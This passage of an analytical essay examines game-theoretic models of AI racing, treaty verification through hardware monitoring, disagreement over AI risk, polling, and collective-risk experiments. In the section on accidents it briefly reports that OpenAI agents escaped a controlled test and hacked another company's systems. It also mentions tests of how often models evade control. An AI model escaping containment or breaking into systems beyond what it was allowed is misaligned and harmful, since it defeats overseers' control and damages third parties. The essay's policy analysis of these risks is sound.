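| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A greater danger therefore allows for slower monitoring. If monitoring lags too long for the level of danger, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma again. Even when pacing is sustainable, the firms may still race, because joint racing is also an equilibrium with any lag. A firm that slows down while its rival races falls behind without making the leading AI any safer.

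The lags are useful for comparison, but we can infer little from them about how many months of lag a real agreement could tolerate. A discount rate of 3 means that profit one unit of time away is worth only 5 per cent of profit today, and no ordinary company would be that impatient if the unit were a year.

One remedy that Fudenberg and Koh discuss is an "embedded evaluator" that would track a company's internal research and development before the company released anything. The evaluator would be an outside body such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems. It would shorten the lag only if the rival learned what it found, so a confidential report to the company's own board would not reassure a competitor.

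In this version of the model, a firm's internal AI systems bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. Loss of control might begin inside a laboratory, though, and a firm that cheated would then face the danger before it earned anything from the new system. That would make cheating less attractive, but the rival would also be in danger before it knew that anything had changed.

#### From firms to governments

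The model has only two players, so a third developer cannot undercut them. Neither player can change how fast safety work advances. Real firms could spend more on safety, which would make pacing easier, but each would prefer its rival to pay. They could also move researchers off safety work in order to race.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments would lose much more than profits in a disaster, which favours pacing, but they may also care more about their relative position. The model represents that concern by raising α and β together. With α at 3 and β at 2, pacing together still becomes better than racing together at a hazard of 0.5, but always racing now remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1.5. The longest tolerable lag in detecting cheating, at a hazard of 0.9, falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Two governments that care about who is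 ahead would therefore need to detect cheating about three times as fast.

Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. If β alone rises from 1 to 1.5, each firm's progress hurts the other more, but a firm gains no more from its own progress. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of only 0.25, and at a hazard of 0.9 it remains possible with a slightly longer lag of 0.68. This is because joint racing is now worse for both firms, so the threat to race is a better deterrent.

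### A rival that might never stop

A firm may also doubt whether its rival would respond to restraint at all. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper from July by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each firm decides only when to stop for good. It learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being rational.

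The danger in this model ends once both firms have stopped. In the paper's numerical example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so a small amount of trust can be enough. If the average delay is 2 units of time, the formulas give:

- If trust is below about 9 per cent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, two rational firms may stop at once or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
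- Above 17 per cent, it becomes worthwhile to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out. At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

Faster monitoring can make it harder for rivals to stop together. Suppose trust is about 8 per cent. If the average delay is more than 2.3 units of time, two rational firms can both stop. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, they race to ruin in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, they can stop together again.

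A firm can plan to stop and then decide to wait until it hears that its rival has stopped. Slow news discourages waiting, because the firm would go on adding to the danger long after the rival had stopped. Faster news makes waiting more attractive, but if each firm waits for the other, neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news travels very fast, because a rational rival will then follow almost at once.

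This is consistent with the later paper, in which a shorter lag always helps. A firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can resume development whenever it likes, so it loses little by pacing while it finds out what its rival is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops first cannot restart if its rival carries on. An agreement that lets each side resume if the other cheats should therefore require less trust at the start. It may also be less durable, because either side can threaten to resume whenever it wants a concession.

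Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, so that stopping only prevents it from growing. If the hazard is λ and each further unit of capability raises it by λ′, a firm stops when the proportional gain in profit from advancing is less than λ′/(*r* + λ). Suppose that gain is 20 per cent, *r* is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.05. The firm stops if the existing hazard is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 25 per cent, but carries on if the hazard is 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Warnings about AI could therefore backfire if they persuade developers that disaster is coming whatever they do.

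### A treaty built into chips

Governments might be able to shorten the delay by monitoring the chips that train and run AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a proposed device that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The device could prove to outsiders what work the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules.

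They include a simple model of whether a treaty that relied on such devices would hold. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each of two powers. Winning a race is worth *U*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one power cheats, the other abandons the treaty as soon as it finds out, and they race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the power that cheated first wins with probability *w*. Cheating doesn't pay if

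*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

The cheat's chance of winning, *w*, depends on how good the monitoring is. It is close to one half if the other side notices the violation at once, and it rises the longer the violation stays hidden. Aarne and Petrie suggest that *U* might be 1.5 and *d* 10 per cent. The treaty is then stable if *w* is below 74 per cent, and they think hardware monitoring could plausibly keep it there. If *U* is 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent, which leaves very little time to detect a violation.

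Aarne and Petrie also write that cheating cannot be worthwhile, however good the cheat's chances, once *d* is above 1/*U*. Their inequality actually gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. If winning is worth 1.5, a danger of 33 per cent is enough, rather than the 67 per cent they give. But if winning is worth 4, the danger has to reach 75 per cent, while their formula puts the threshold at 25. The error therefore makes treaties look safer than they are when the prize is large, which is when a government would be most tempted to cheat.

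They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state that cheats has less to fear, and the limit on *w* in their main example falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

A power that is far ahead may not join a treaty. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to it and it would win a race 80 per cent of the time. At a 10 per cent danger, racing is worth 1.08, so it refuses. At a 20 per cent danger, racing is worth 0.96, so it joins. Between those levels, the weaker power could offer concessions that raise the treaty's value to the stronger one above 1.

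Even a treaty that no one wants to break could collapse after a false alarm. Finding one secret data centre would also raise the question of how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to win back some trust.

#### Watching and blocking

The devices could report violations or prevent them. If they only report violations, every government keeps plenty of unrestricted computing power, and a collapse of the treaty could start a very fast race. If they prevent violations, a government that finds a flaw in the design could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, which would make *w* much higher.

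Rules built into chips would also need updating as AI changed. If every major power had to approve each update, none could use the rules against another, but any of them could block a new restriction, so the rules would tighten only as far as the least worried government would accept.

Neither type of device is useful unless governments trust it, and each may suspect a rival of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs design the device together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supply its own security processor and the system shut down if the processors disagree.

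They would also pull finished devices at random for detailed testing. If inspectors tested one in a thousand devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. This is useful against a government that needs many compromised chips to train a forbidden model. But smuggling an existing model out of the system might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of testing.

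### What inspectors would have to find

Governments could secretly make or stockpile chips without the devices, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had proposed many ways to check compliance but had said little about how to combine them. Combining methods well would make up for the weak points in each, but a poor combination could create new ones. The report also found that researchers had barely examined many practical questions, which made it hard to judge what was feasible. This counts against both treating verification as a solved problem that lacks only political will and dismissing it as impossible.

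*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether such agreements are necessary at all. The United States might not need one if it could keep its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. That approach is close to Aschenbrenner's plan and carries the same risk of provoking an attack. The paper also points out that many verification methods could help a government enforce domestic rules. A country could therefore start developing and testing them before any treaty exists.

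In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the lack of trust between China and the United States the core constraint. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and instead proposes joint exercises, exchanges on how to test AI for safety, talks on terminology, and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

None of this would uncover a secret project, but it might make each side somewhat more confident in the other. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. In the build-or-pause model, if the danger is 20 per cent, a country that is 40 per cent confident in its rival needs only a little more reassurance. If the danger is 11 per cent, it would need to be 90 per cent confident, and a few exchanges between experts seem unlikely to achieve that.

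The incident channel could be especially valuable because, as Xiao warns, a government may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack when trust is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, news of what a rival has done arrives late but is never wrong. If it could be wrong, threatening to race forever after any violation would be dangerous, since one mistaken report would end an agreement that both sides had kept. Rivals would do better to investigate first and respond in proportion, though that would give a real cheat more time.

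### When knowledge of a rival is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues, whose model of teams that skimp on safety appeared earlier, found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have full enmity and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. If nobody knows either team's capability, both take full precautions and there is no danger. The chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

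When both teams' capabilities are public, a team that knows it is slightly behind drops its precautions to catch up. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, whereas a lead of 1 or more lets the leader take full precautions and still win. On average, the added risk from close races outweighs the added safety from one-sided ones.

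This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. Part of the answer is that Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states with performance *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

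1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. It is separate from the size of the prize. A lead of 0.2 wins 69 per cent of the time if *m* is 4 and 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 20.

Suppose two states have full enmity towards each other and know they are equally capable. In this model, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent when *m* is 4 and 90 per cent when *m* is 20. Cutting corners is much more tempting when a small improvement is almost sure to decide the race.

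Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, disclosure lowers the danger on average, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the harm when they learn that they are close.

The atomic bomb is an example of the harm that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. The American government put speed before safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

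It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology extends an existing one than when researchers still have to find an idea that works. If superintelligence requires only larger versions of today's systems, publishing exactly how close the competitors are could be harmful. If it requires new discoveries, openness about capabilities is probably safer.

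The effect of information also depends on what the players can do with it. In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side chooses its precautions once. Learning that a rival is close can tempt a side to take more risk, but it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each side can respond to what the other does, so information lets a firm make its restraint conditional on its rival's. News that a competitor has nearly caught up may therefore lead to more risk-taking if there is no agreement, while news that the competitor is keeping to an agreed pace helps the agreement survive.

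Inspectors could try to certify only that each project is below an agreed limit, without revealing how far below it is or which methods it uses. This would not keep the competitors' positions entirely secret, because the products each company releases also show roughly how capable it is.

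## Uncertainty and disagreement about the danger

Governments act on the danger they believe in, which may differ from the real one and from the one their rivals believe in. Suppose that two countries in the build-or-pause model disagree. One, the sceptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent. The other, the worried country, puts it at 20 per cent. Each knows what the other thinks, and they agree that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. By its own estimate, each country's payoffs are:

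| | Sceptic (2%) | Worried country (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| It pauses while the other builds | −1.16 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.18 | −1.8 |

The sceptic builds regardless of what the worried country does. The worried country would pause if the sceptic did too, but it can see that the sceptic won't, so it also builds, because its payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it pauses alone. It does so even though it thinks the race has a one in five chance of ruining everyone.

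If both governments had put the danger at 11 per cent, the average of their estimates, they would have been in a stag hunt and could have paused together, although each would have needed about 90 per cent confidence that the other would pause. A single government that gives equal weight to estimates of 2 and 20 per cent also acts as if the danger were 11 per cent, but disagreement between two governments does not average out in this way. More developers make the problem worse, because the least worried one can start the race. If each of five developers independently has a 20 per cent chance of thinking the danger too small to matter, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent.

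The sceptic prefers a mutual pause (0) to a mutual race (−0.18). If the worried country can see the sceptic start to build and can respond in time, those are the sceptic's only real options, and it should pause. Otherwise, the worried country could offer the sceptic a concession in return for pausing. A concession worth between 0.80 and 1.8 would leave both better off by their own estimates. But the prospect of concessions would give every government a reason to seem less worried than it is.

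### Games with a collective disaster

Researchers have studied how people respond to a shared danger by having them play for real money. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put players in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability that they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities:

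| Chance of loss | Groups that reached the target | Average left if all pay half | Average left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The last two columns follow from the rules. At a 10 per cent risk, the players were right not to pay, since meeting the target would have cost them more than their expected loss from missing it. At 90 per cent, they had a strong common interest in meeting it, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly.

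These players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people do not know this. They found that fear of crossing a known threshold made avoiding disaster "virtually assured", even when players were unsure how much a disaster would cost them. But cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

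A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg measured how much uncertainty it takes to do this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each of ten players had €11 to spend and another €20 at stake. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges, then bought their chips in a single round. Ten groups played each version of the game.

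| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Groups that avoided it | Value of one more chip to its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | €15.05 if it is the 150th |
| 145 to 155 | 40% | about €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | about €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | about €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | about €0.20 |

The last column, which again follows from the rules, explains the collapse. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, one more chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays €0.05, so an expensive chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. For the ten players together, the same chip is worth about €2, twice its price. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. An expensive chip is worth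 its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and the only uncertain version in which any groups succeeded had a range of 10.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If a disaster might cost each player anything from €10 to €20, the 150th chip still saves its buyer €15 on average. Each player's contribution can still determine whether the disaster happens.

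In the uncertain games, players also pledged less than they had proposed as a group target, and then paid less than they had pledged, according to Hurlstone and colleagues. Barrett and Dannenberg thought this could explain why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they were blind to the risk. Something similar may be happening with AI. Roussel and colleagues mention that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies have continued to build more powerful systems since then.

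### How far the games carry over to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Suppose that one more step in capability is worth 0.15 to the country that takes it, and that crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe in which each of two countries loses 9. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the first step has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is an expected loss of 0.09 for each country. The country takes the step because it gains more than it expects to lose, although the combined expected loss of 0.18 leaves the two countries together 0.03 worse off. If the threshold were equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, each country's expected loss from the first step would be 0.9, and the country would not take it.

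The pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh avoids this problem by assuming that both firms know where the safety threshold is. If they did not, each could convince itself that the next step was still safe. A treaty could set a limit that everyone can see, but crossing it slightly would not cause a disaster, so penalties would have to deter violations the way fear of disaster does in the experiments when the threshold is known.

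The argument about thresholds may apply better to large states than to small groups of students. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that emissions cuts by China or the United States could alone determine whether the world crosses a climate threshold. Each would then have a selfish reason to cut if it were confident that enough others would. The two leading AI powers are in a similar position. Governments can also talk for longer than the students could, and talking helps. In one experiment with rich and poor players, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, non-binding pledges greatly raised the chance of avoiding disaster because the rich could signal that they would pay more.

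A more important reason the experiments are too optimistic about AI is that they offer no prize for winning. A player who held back money ended up a few euros richer than the others but gained no power over them, so nobody had to worry about being conquered by someone who contributed less. The stakes were also tiny compared with the survival of a country, which might make governments more careful than the players, or more desperate.

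Some experiments were designed to resemble international politics more closely. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies did best. A country using one contributes less than its share and relies on the others to make up the difference, since they will suffer too if the target is missed. This resembles the bargain between the sceptic and the worried country, in which the side that fears the disaster more gives up more to prevent it.

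In all these experiments, every player also heard the same account of the danger from a source nobody had reason to distrust, but people who disagree about AI have no such source.

### What experts and sceptics believe

The survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues use to justify their 15 per cent risk took place in late 2023 but appeared in a journal only in 2025. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the danger at 10 per cent or more, the crossover in the build-or-pause example, so the field was split almost evenly over which game applied.

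Estimates also vary among the people who build AI systems. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade above 10 per cent.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known sceptic. He does not think today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into the goals of future systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would give companies and governments time to find and fix its faults.

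This second kind of scepticism is less of an obstacle to restraint than it seems, because it lowers the prize as well as the danger. Suppose a government values winning at only 0.1 instead of 1 and puts the danger at 2 per cent. The crossover falls to about 1 per cent, so the government is in a stag hunt and would rather pause than build alone. It might not bother to negotiate, but it would have little reason to race either. A government that believes in the prize but not the danger is a bigger obstacle. President Trump seems closest to this position. He has stressed the prize and, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, has called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

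### What the public believes

Americans' answers about the danger of AI depend heavily on the question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 62 per cent of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But when ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans how high the risk of extinction was, only 33 per cent called it high, according to The Pulse of NH. These answers don't conflict, since a person can be very concerned about a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

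Even people who think extinction is likely may not act on that belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. Yet in the September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73 per cent of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to keep a lead over other countries, and 23 per cent thought the reverse. The question did not cover what a rival might do with the lead.

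Comparable figures on catastrophe are hard to find for other countries, but general attitudes to AI differ widely. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80 per cent in Indonesia, 40 per cent in Canada, 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Online samples in China lean towards educated city dwellers, and people can think a technology useful and still fear how it will develop.

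In the model, though, only the beliefs of the people who decide whether to build matter, and leaders may disagree with their publics. The American public is much more worried about AI than the Chinese public, but the American president says he is not worried at all. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control among the risks of AI, though outsiders can't easily tell how much weight he gives it. Someone who inferred the two governments' positions from polls could easily reverse them.

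### Is the perceived danger rising?

Roussel and colleagues base their claim that the perceived danger is rising largely on single polls, open letters and summits from 2023. A poll taken once cannot show a trend, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The few questions that pollsters have repeated have produced mixed results.

General unease about AI has grown since 2021, mostly in the first two years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. Adults under 30 are an exception. Gallup (2026) found that the share of them who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent.

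Americans' fear that AI will cause human extinction has both fallen and risen. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That share fell to 43 per cent in November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then recorded a new rise after March 2025. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI might get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025.

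Expert opinion looks even steadier, at least up to 2023. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad outcome for humanity, such as extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent each time, even though AI improved enormously over those seven years.

Roussel and colleagues also point to government action, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so their example shows that official concern can also fall quickly. The public is more uneasy about AI than it was five years ago, but there is only weak evidence that more people expect a catastrophe. Pollsters rarely ask people to weigh a catastrophe against the value of winning, which is the comparison that matters in the model.

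### Would an accident change minds?

A serious but survivable accident may not settle the argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and polls from before and after give a rough idea of the effect. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that in March, 55 per cent of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, the figure was 53 per cent. Reuters found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, but a change that small could be chance.

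These polls show that an alarming accident can leave public opinion almost unchanged. They do not measure the incident's effect on officials and company leaders, which may have been greater.

Two countries can also interpret an accident in the same way and end up disagreeing more about the danger. Suppose the sceptic and the worried country agree that such an accident is four times as likely if superintelligence would escape control as it is if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the worried country's estimate should rise from 20 to 50 per cent and the sceptic's from 2 to about 7.5 per cent. The gap between them grows from 18 percentage points to more than 42, and the sceptic still prefers to build. The accident would have to be more than 5.4 times as likely in the dangerous case to push the sceptic's estimate above 10 per cent. Even then, the sceptic would prefer to pause only if it were almost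 certain that the worried country would pause too.

Governments may also disagree about what an accident shows. A government that blames it on a badly designed test will think it was just as likely with a controllable technology, so its estimate of the danger should stay at 2 per cent. An accident can also make winning look more valuable. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers by itself, governments can see what it could do to an enemy's. Suppose the accident raises a government's estimate of the danger to 12 per cent but also doubles the value it puts on winning. The crossover then rises from 10 to 18 per cent, so the government is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

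Americans' views on AI already divide partly along party lines. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Republicans are more likely to stress competition with China. But most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

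Careful discussion does not necessarily lead people to agree about the danger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and AI experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The participants had no national interest in the answer, yet the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' barely moved from about 0.1 per cent.

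A warning is more useful if it shows how close the danger is. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people, who played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Players could discuss targets and make pledges. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups given only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

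| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | 70% |

The vaguer warning removed 70 per cent of the uncertainty but had very little effect. The precise warning clearly increased payments in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups of each kind, its effect on the success rate could have been due to chance. Only 20 per cent of the groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although that was just $22 per player.

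Most AI accidents are more like the vague warning. They show that a system can do something its makers did not intend, but reveal little about how much more capable it would have to be before nobody could stop it. Tests that track how often successive models evade control would come closer to the precise warning, if both countries believed the results. In the experiment, a computer gave all six players the same message, but the first account of a real accident usually comes from the company responsible, and a foreign government may suspect the company of hiding carelessness or exaggerating its product's power. Either government would find it harder to dismiss investigators from both countries who could examine the same records.

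## Whether a common threat makes people feel like one group

In the models so far, rivals weigh the danger, the prize and sometimes their lead over each other. A common threat might also change how they feel about each other. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. If AI can have the same effect, Americans and Chinese people might start to see each other more as fellow humans than as rivals.

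People favour members of their own group even when a coin toss decided who belongs to it, but their idea of who belongs can change. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) summarises Gaertner and Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, in which people who come to think of two groups as one larger group extend their favouritism to the former outsiders.

The build-or-pause model gives an idea of how much such a change could matter. Suppose that each country adds to its own payoff a fraction *a* of its rival's. Building alone is then worth 1 − 10*q* + *a*(−1 − 8*q*), and a mutual pause is still worth 0. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at

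*q*\* = (1 − *a*) / (10 + 8*a*)

| Weight on the rival's payoff (*a*) | Danger needed for a stag hunt | Confidence needed to pause at a 20% danger |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | none is enough |
| 0 | 10% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 15% |

Fellow feeling between rivals makes a small difference when it is weak, but strong fellow feeling would achieve much of what a treaty would. Hostility has the opposite effect. A country that subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own behaves exactly like the country with *k* = 1 that wanted to be ahead.

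### Robbers Cave

The best-known experiment on reconciling rival groups took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) gives the full account. The psychologist Roger Brown called the experiment the most successful field experiment ever conducted on conflict between groups (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*).

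Muzafer Sherif and his team divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers. The groups settled in separately before the staff had them compete against each other. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that the boys came to dislike and stereotype the other group, and eventually avoided it even during pleasant activities. Shared meals and films did not end the hostility, according to Psychology Fanatic's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. The hostility was reduced by a series of "superordinate goals", which were problems that both groups wanted to solve and neither could solve alone.

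In one of these problems, the camp's drinking water failed, which the staff blamed on "vandals". Age of the Sage's *intergroup relations, group psychology realistic conflict theory* recounts how the Eagles and the Rattlers searched the pipes separately while everyone grew thirstier. They found a tank that was almost full, and both groups focused on its outlet. Another problem was a stalled food truck.

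The Australian psychologist Gina Perry later re-examined this work in her book *The Lost Boys*, using archival notes and new interviews. According to Publishers Weekly, she uncovers "deep flaws" in the work, though the reviewer found the book unsatisfying. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, says that the boys were "encouraged to bully, harass, and demonize each other". An article on Perry's research in This Land Press describes researchers posing as camp staff and creating the situations that put the boys in conflict.

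This criticism mainly weakens the idea that groups become enemies whenever they compete. But the adults also arranged the reconciliation, so it is hard to tell how much of the hostility or the reconciliation would have happened without them. There was also no comparison camp where hostile groups were given no shared problems, and a quarrel only days old might have faded anyway.

Even if the result is right, it may not apply to AI. The boys worked side by side and could see at once whether they had succeeded. Two countries that pause AI development each do so at home, mostly where the other can't see, and if they succeed, nothing happens. The boys could also blame the water shortage on someone outside both groups.

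### Robots as the other group

Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested the idea with machines in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They reasoned that Christians and Muslims have different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood, so thinking about robots might make the differences between people look small. In a newspaper article about the research, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), they compared robot workers with the invaders in the film *Independence Day*, who drive the people of the earth to band together.

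They ran six studies. Most of them measured attitudes to people of another race, religion or sexual orientation and to immigrants.

| What the study compared | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More and less anxiety about robots | 181 | More anxiety went with less prejudice (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| An article saying robots are taking jobs, and one calling them a fad | 323 | Less prejudice after the first article, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
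| Rating a robot as well as human groups, and rating only the humans | 599 | Human groups scored 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Sharing out bonuses in a community with robots, and in one without | 729 | Gap between white and Black workers of $1.29 with robots and $4.67 without |
| An essay about robots, and one about an anxious moment or breakfast | 583 | No overall effect on prejudice |
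| A short text about robots, and one about choosing leaders | 607 | Human groups scored 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale |

In the bonus study, participants imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 among its workers. An equal share would have been $100 each. The gap between white and Asian workers' bonuses also narrowed, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could have been due to chance.

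The last two studies also measured whether thinking about robots made people feel closer to humanity as a whole. In the essay study, participants sorted 12 groups, such as Muslims, Hispanics and right-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or another box. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box than those who had not. In the final study, participants chose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle for themselves and the other for humanity. Those who had read about robots chose circles with more overlap, and the effect was similar for white, Black and Hispanic Americans.

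Pooling all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimated that thinking about robots reduced prejudice by 0.26 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if thinking about robots had no effect.

Some of the results have other explanations. The study with two articles had no neutral group, so the "fad" article might have raised prejudice rather than the other article lowering it. People who have just considered a humanoid robot as a husband for their daughter may give any human a higher score without feeling closer to other humans. In the final study, participants read a request to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find.

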